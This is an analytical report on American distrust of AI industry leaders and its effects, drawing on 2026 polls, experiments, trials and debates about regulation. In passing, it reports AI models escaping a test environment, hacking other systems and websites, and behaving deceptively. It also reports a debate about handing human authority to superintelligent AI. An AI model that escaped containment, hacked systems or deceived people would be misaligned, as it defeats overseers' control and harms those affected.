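Axios says that predictions of a "job-loss bloodbath" are clearly influencing the public mood, but it doesn't test that claim. People also have more immediate reasons to worry. In a poll by Axios and the Generation Lab, 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because of AI. Axios adds that such losses are much rarer than people think. *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* (Stewart and Tanner, 2026) notes that some employers may be blaming AI for layoffs they wanted to make anyway.

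If warnings about jobs cause distrust, it is because people believe them. This is almost the opposite of the theory that people distrust leaders for failed forecasts. Amodei's warning runs until 2030, so nobody can yet say it has failed.

Altman seems to think the warnings did harm. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* reports that he said in an August 2026 podcast that the industry had not done a very good job of explaining AI. He complained that many people building it had talked of "a 25% chance we're going to destroy the world" while racing ahead, or had said that half of jobs would disappear within a year. If he meant Amodei, he was exaggerating, since Amodei warned about the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years. Altman also benefits if the public blames his rivals' tone for the backlash, and he himself called superhuman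 machine intelligence a grave threat in 2015.

Executives have since talked less about mass layoffs and more about AI helping people do their jobs. Stewart and Tanner of the Brookings Institution think this treats the problem as one of public relations when young people have real grievances. The change could also backfire, because people who remember the earlier warnings may conclude that leaders say whatever suits them.

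### Suspected motives

In a May 2026 survey of 2,064 American adults, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies and developers were trying to do by encouraging people to use AI. Respondents answered yes or no to each of four aims:

| Aim | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Under 30 | 45 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace human workers | 78% | 83% | 71% | 72% | 81% |
| Give themselves more power | 78% | 83% | 75% | 71% | 81% |
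| Advance science and medicine | 71% | 70% | 79% | 65% | 73% |
| Make tasks easier for people | 68% | 65% | 76% | 68% | 68% |

Many people think companies have both good and bad motives. Since 78% said companies want to replace workers and 71% said they want to advance science, at least 49% must have said both. At least 56% must have said companies want both to replace workers and to gain power. A person who thinks an executive wants to cure cancer and also wants more power has a reason to distrust him that is unrelated to his forecasts.

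The survey included no question about whether these motives caused people's distrust, and "making money" was not among the aims it listed. Its results also don't match the pattern of trust by age. People under 30 trust businesses least in Gallup's survey, but in this one they were less likely than people aged 45 to 64 to suspect companies of wanting power or to replace workers. The two surveys measure different things, so this is only weak evidence that suspected motives are not the main cause of distrust.

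YouGov had an AI system interview people so that they could raise their own concerns. Nearly a third (32%) talked about corporate responsibility, mostly negatively. The topic covered profit motives, transparency and the need for leaders to explain clearly what AI can and cannot do, so some of these people may have been complaining about hype, but the category is too broad to show how many. More people said they did not trust the information AI gave them.

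Ordinary business decisions can also feed distrust. In late 2025, OpenAI tested app suggestions inside ChatGPT conversations, and many users took them for advertisements. OpenAI switched the suggestions off within days, as Stewart and Tanner describe, then announced in February 2026 that it would test real advertisements. Users who felt misled by this could come to doubt OpenAI's priorities even if they had never heard its claims about AGI.

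### Disputes over leaders' honesty

The most serious accusation of dishonesty against an AI leader came from OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed him, later said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund.

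A law firm that OpenAI hired to review Altman's dismissal concluded in March 2024 that his conduct had not required it. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety or OpenAI's statements to investors. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot verify much of this. If the review was right, the dispute had little to do with hype. In May 2024 Altman apologised for exit agreements that let OpenAI cancel former employees' shares if they criticised the company, and said he had not known about the clause.

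In the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyers and OpenAI's each attacked the honesty of the other side's leader. Someone who watched could reasonably come away distrusting both men.

The polls don't clearly show an effect from either episode. Gallup's measure of trust in businesses' use of AI rose for two years after 2023, though most of those businesses had nothing to do with Altman. Trust in AI brands began to fall in late 2025, months before the trial, so the trial cannot have started the decline. In the CNBC poll of young adults that August, Altman was the second most trusted of nine executives, though respondents had to judge executives they may never have heard of. If the trial had badly damaged him in particular, he would probably have done worse than rivals who were never in court. A poll that asked the same people about him before and after the trial would be much better evidence.

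The dismissal and the trial may matter more to people who follow the industry closely and know the details. An accusation from a director who worked with Altman is stronger evidence about his honesty than a wrong forecast, which an honest person could easily make.

### Safety incidents, politics and older distrust

Safety incidents, such as unreleased models hacking websites in 2026, give people another reason to doubt that leaders have their products under control. Quinnipiac's September poll came after warnings about rogue agents, but it can't show whether the warnings lowered trust because its question about leaders has no earlier result for comparison.

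Politics seems to explain differences between groups better than it explains the overall level of distrust. In the CBS News survey, Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to think AI companies wanted to replace workers, but 71% of Republicans thought so too. The parties disagreed far more about whether government policy would make sure that people used AI appropriately. About 52% of Republicans thought it would, compared with 20% of Democrats. Opinions of President Trump probably account for much of that gap. Two-thirds of all adults doubted that government policy would do this, and CBS News (2026) notes that they were especially likely to expect AI to lead to job losses. People who expect harm and don't expect anyone to prevent it have to rely on the companies' goodwill, so it worries them more if they don't trust the companies' leaders.

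General distrust of business could explain most of the distrust of AI leaders. In Pew's November survey, confidence in technology leaders was only five points lower than confidence in business leaders. If nearly everyone who distrusts business leaders also distrusts technology leaders, only that gap needs an explanation specific to technology.

Stewart and Tanner also trace the reaction against AI to the past decade, when Americans lost confidence in technology companies faster than in other institutions. They cite a 2023 Brookings analysis in which the youngest adults had lost confidence in these companies fastest. It includes a warning that the public would give new technologies such as language models a shorter period of goodwill. Microsoft helps fund Brookings, but this conclusion does not favor Microsoft.

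In the spring of 2026, graduating students booed several speakers who praised AI, including a property executive and the head of a record label. Neither ran an AI company or had a record of forecasting AGI. Students also heckled Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, whose prediction of world-class AI mathematicians was close to coming true. Few of the students are likely to have known about his prediction, and knowing about it probably would not have changed their reaction.

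Longstanding distrust explains recent changes less well. It already existed in 2023, when trust in businesses' use of AI began to improve, so something else must have pushed trust down after 2025. Of the causes pollsters have measured, fears about jobs best fit the timing of that decline, though nobody has shown that they caused it.

### How much could missed forecasts explain?

A missed AGI forecast could have little effect on the polls even if some people react strongly, because it can only change the minds of people who knew about the forecast and previously trusted the leader. Suppose 30% of adults heard an executive say that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, half of them noticed that the deadline had passed, and 40% of those who noticed had trusted him. Only 6% of adults could then lose trust in him because of the miss, and if a third of them did, his trust rating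 would fall by two points. These percentages are made up, but the real ones would have to be much higher for missed forecasts to explain why 74% of Americans have little or no trust in AI leaders.

The effect could be larger if people come to believe that AI executives generally exaggerate. They could pick up that belief from a friend or a headline without hearing a predicted date for AGI. Promises about present products may also do more damage than promises about AGI. Anyone who uses a chatbot can catch it making things up, which is like getting free feedback in Sah and colleagues' experiment. Someone who has heard that AI is as clever as a person with a doctorate, and then sees it invent a source, has reason to distrust the people selling it before any AGI prediction for 2027 can be checked.

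Distrust can also lead people to see a forecast as hype. People who already dislike Altman are more likely to decide that his 2025 forecast about AI agents failed, while admirers can point to the coding agents that companies did start using. Participants in the weight experiment, by contrast, could not dispute a stranger's weight. A poll showing that people who distrust AI leaders also think their forecasts were hype would be weak evidence that the hype caused the distrust.

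An experiment could test whether failed forecasts or frightening ones do more to make people distrust AI executives. Each participant would read about one executive's forecast, either that AI would cure diseases or that it would eliminate jobs, and learn whether it came true. If failure matters more, both failed forecasts should lower trust. If fear matters more, participants should least trust the executive who correctly predicted job losses.

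## What distrust of AI leaders changes

Distrust of AI leaders has not stopped people from using their products. It may have increased support for regulation and made executives more careful about how they talk. But fears about jobs, electricity bills and safety also encourage these changes, and nobody has measured how much is due to distrust.

### Using products from companies people distrust

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that Americans use AI much more than they did two years ago, and The Next Web (2026) reports that Pew also found a rise in use at work. The share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, according to Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly*, but it has since fallen.

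| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use AI chatbots (Pew) | 33% in 2024 | 49% |
| Adults who use ChatGPT (Pew) | 34% in 2025 | 44% |
| Workers who use AI in their jobs (Pew) | 16% in 2024 | 21% |
| Adults who trust businesses to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | 27% |

In 2024 Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot. That wording would, if anything, have counted more people as users than the present one does, so the growth in use is real. Trust and use both rose until 2025 and have moved in opposite directions only in the past year.

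People can rely on a product without trusting its maker if they can check the results or if, as Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust implies, they have little to lose. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a soup recipe can judge the result by tasting it, so Altman's motives hardly matter. Other people use AI because their employer tells them to.

In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, at least 27% of adults must have used AI for research even though they thought they could trust its information only some of the time or hardly ever. More adults had used AI for research (51%) than for medical advice (20%) or personal advice (15%). This may be because mistakes in medical or personal advice could do more harm, or because fewer people wanted such advice. When Quinnipiac asked people to imagine that AI had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted both AI and a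 human, and only 3% wanted to rely on AI alone.

Distrust may therefore affect how people use AI more than whether they use it. But people who trust AI less don't necessarily use it better. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), explanations of the risks of asking chatbots about health lowered participants' trust without making them more confident about when to rely on a chatbot.

None of these surveys can show how many people would use AI if they trusted its leaders. Use might have grown even faster with that trust. Distrust of one executive could also move customers to a rival without changing the total number of AI users, since it is very easy to switch from ChatGPT to another chatbot.

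### Support for regulation

In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Asked about the pace of development, 30% said AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% said they should slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults from the same month, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to say too fast.

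Distrust of AI leaders cannot fully explain why 86% wanted independent standards. Although 74% had little or no trust in the leaders, 24% had at least some, so at least 10% of respondents must have both had some trust in them and wanted independent standards. That is at least two in five of those who had some trust.

Quinnipiac's question mentioned only one drawback, slower development, and some people might have answered differently if it had mentioned China. In the poll that Labow describes, about eight in ten adults thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). So mentioning China would probably reduce support for standards but still leave a majority in favor.

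Many people distrust the government too. Ground News' *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a summary of Pew's survey, reports that 59% doubted that American companies would develop AI responsibly and 67% lacked confidence in government oversight. In Labow's figures, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Independent standards may be popular partly because people hope they won't have to trust either companies or politicians.

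In focus groups in July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played arguments about AI risk to conservatives and liberals and measured their reactions with dials. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), conservatives preferred specific rules, such as making companies report worrying incidents, to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. Participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, so many of them probably had other reasons, such as jobs or harm to children.

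The evidence that distrust causes support for regulation is therefore weak, though the idea is plausible. Public support also doesn't automatically produce laws. President Trump resisted calls to slow AI development because he feared China would gain an advantage, even though 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. The FTC began its inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI after security incidents, which would have given it a reason to act even if the public had trusted both companies.

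### Data centres and the midterms

In November 2026, voters could oppose the AI industry more directly, through local ballot measures about data centres. CNBC counted 41 of these measures in 10 states, and voters sided against the industry in almost all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

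These results are good evidence that people don't want data centres near them, but poor evidence about why. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed having an AI data centre in their community. Of those opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons, so nobody could choose distrust of the company. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77% of Americans worried that AI data centres would raise electricity costs.

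A homeowner who expects a data center to raise her electricity bill has a reason to vote against it even if she admires Altman. She might also vote against one that would store bank records. Distrust could still matter when a company promises jobs or offers to pay for new power lines, because voters who don't believe the promise would expect only the drawbacks. A survey could test this by describing the same data center and offer to everyone, but randomly varying whether an AI company or a bank was behind the project.

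Distrust had even less visible effect on the congressional elections. In October, Johnson (2026) argued in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that it could matter, since most voters did not trust AI leaders to decide in society's best interests. Democrats then won both houses by wide margins. But in Labow's figures from late September, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, a gap far too small to explain those margins.

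Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also concluded that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly, pro-safety groups had done well, and strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Politicians may respond to these results even if AI changed few votes, because they care about what could lose them the next election.

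### Do broken promises make people ignore warnings?

If the public stops believing AI leaders, it might ignore their warnings about a real danger. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when AGI does arrive. He mainly blames people who warn that AI could destroy humanity, because he thinks they made existing models sound far more powerful than they were. Some of his examples of AI's limits are out of date, such as his 2025 claim that there was no evidence AI could compete with human scientists outside menial work, but his worry about credibility doesn't depend on them.

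Some commentators already dismiss the warnings. An article in the business magazine Raconteur calls fearmongering a "well-oiled feature of the AI business model" that keeps money coming in while real problems go unchallenged.

Most of the public has not reacted that way. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. At least 47% of adults must have both had this concern and distrusted AI leaders. It makes sense to hold both views, since a dangerous technology is more frightening when people you don't trust control it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

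This doesn't refute Marcus. Hacking incidents or warnings from scientists may have made people worried, and they might have been even more worried if executives had been more believable. Telling a pollster that you are concerned also requires no sacrifice. The real test would be an emergency in which an executive asked people to make one, such as losing access to AI systems they depend on at work.

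Experiments can at least show whether people respond to warnings. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest set, three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants read five headlines with short introductions on one of three topics: AI wiping out humanity, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks and benefits of AI.

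Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, where the increase was 0.31 points, but after a correction for testing many hypotheses, that result could easily have been due to chance.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as critics of the industry often say. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result after correction. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference probably due to chance. All groups considered present harms more likely than a catastrophe.

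Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to headlines at random, so their results are strong evidence that warnings can still affect opinion, at least right after people read them. The results are only indirect evidence about Marcus's worry, because Hoes and Gilardi did not first show people a broken promise or test whether a warning works less well when it comes from an executive. They also ran the experiments before the best-known AGI deadlines had passed.

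Engagious came closer to testing whether the messenger affects how persuasive a warning is. In its first script, it argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. This was much more persuasive, and many participants were horrified. They also disbelieved many of the industry's claims about miraculous gains in health, food production and the economy.

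These results suggest that AI leaders' names add little to a warning, at least for conservatives. But Engagious tested the two scripts weeks apart, didn't randomly assign people to them, and changed other parts of the script. A vivid true story might also have worked better than a list of worried people even if everyone on the list had been widely trusted.

### How leaders have changed their message

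In August 2026, Altman complained that the industry had frightened people and suggested what it should say instead. According to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*, he wanted to present AI as a source of "more power and personal freedom", and predicted a boom in people starting small businesses. He mocked the existing message as an announcement to "dear peasants" about the gifts AI companies would give them.

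Executives kept talking about danger. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported OpenAI's new position just over two weeks later. Castro reports that in September Altman told the United Nations Security Council that AI systems could make decisions people no longer understood or controlled. He may see no conflict between this and his advice in August, since both times he promised that people would keep control. He was also speaking to different audiences, first podcast listeners, who are potential customers, and then diplomats, who can regulate AI.

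In November, executives argued publicly about who should be in control. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic.

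Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Amodei. In February, Amodei said that society would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". *Machines of Loving Grace* suggested a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in humans, perhaps using values derived from people. But Amodei had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

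Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called letting AI govern society a terrible idea, but had mixed views on letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. This distinction between governing and completing tasks fits his remark about safety-critical cases well if he meant things like driving. It fits his economic idea less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, though he had offered that idea only as a possibility.

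He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing what their companies were building. The criticism is fair because every leading developer is trying to automate more work, but it also applies to Anthropic. The Straits Times reports that Claude was speeding up work on the company's next model. Amodei said that companies might need to limit how independently AI builds new AI, or slow some uses so that people could adapt to losing jobs. Without a threshold or a date, nobody can check whether a company has kept to such limits.

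There is some direct evidence that public opinion influenced this argument. Mills reports that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of handing over decisions because they feared it would feed the backlash against AI. Mills's source is anonymous, and the leaders had other reasons to speak up. Their models were getting more powerful, and criticizing Anthropic could help its competitors. The change in tone is also much easier to see than any change in what the companies do.

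### What could make claims more credible

Executives could do several things to make their claims easier to believe, but each would address only some of the reasons for doubt.

| Remedy | What it would verify | What it would not verify |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecasts with probabilities | Whether an event happened on time and, after many forecasts, whether the leader's confidence was justified | Whether the leader believed the forecast |
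| Public scoring | Whether the leader forecasts better than other people on the same questions | Skill at predicting AGI, until the AGI forecasts come due |
| Bets | Whether the leader will accept a loss for being wrong | Whether the belief has a good basis |
| Disclosure of financial interests | What the leader gains if people believe the claim | Whether the claim is true or sincere |
| Outside auditors | Whether a company follows the safety procedures they examine | AGI dates, or the leader's motives |

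A useful forecast would give the chance that a named outside judge will find that AI can do a specified set of jobs by the end of 2028. It should also give the chance that this won't happen. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that people can see a risk as smaller when told there is a 90% chance of avoiding it than when told there is a 10% chance of it happening.

Even ten precise forecasts would reveal little about an executive's calibration. Suppose he gives a 70% chance to each of ten unrelated events, but such events happen only half the time. There is still about a 17% chance that seven or more of them will happen, which would make him look well calibrated or even too cautious.

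Public scoring would work best if executives didn't choose their own questions, because they could pick easy ones. They could, for example, answer the same monthly questions as LEAP's experts, though they would still have an advantage on questions about their own products. The scores would also have to be easy to find, since most people in Sah and colleagues' experiment would not pay even a small amount to check an adviser. News outlets could help by printing an executive's record next to his latest prediction.

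Bets work only if losing would hurt, so the stakes for a trillionaire like Musk would have to be far above a million dollars. A leader who expects AGI to make money irrelevant also has little reason to want winnings after it arrives. A sceptic can solve this second problem by paying first. If the sceptic gives an executive $100,000 now, and the executive must pay back $300,000 in 2030 unless AGI has arrived, the executive should accept only if he thinks the chance of AGI by then is above two-thirds (ignoring interest). They would still need an independent judge, since the executive's company might otherwise announce AGI so that he could avoid paying.

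Regularly disclosing financial interests would be simpler, and it would let people see which claims could make a leader richer without waiting for a lawsuit to reveal those interests, as happened with Altman's outside investments. It could also leave people more suspicious, because nearly every AI leader has a lot to gain. That suspicion might be reasonable, but it wouldn't help anyone tell which leaders believe their own optimistic claims.

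Outside auditors are the only remedy on the list that the companies have jointly agreed to. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX will hire them by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they know exactly what to check. The commitments are also voluntary, whereas the 86% in Quinnipiac's poll wanted the government to require companies to meet independent standards.

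Audits could show whether a company tests its models and reports incidents as it says it does. That would be better evidence of integrity than an executive's assurances, if the auditors can see what they need, publish what they find and don't depend too heavily on the companies for future business. The public may still doubt auditors who come from the field of AI science. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general.

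People who already believe the leaders' warnings about jobs have a different complaint. They want to know how they will earn a living, and they would not learn that from a better forecast or a safety audit. If Amodei had a perfect forecasting record, his prediction about entry-level office work would worry them more.
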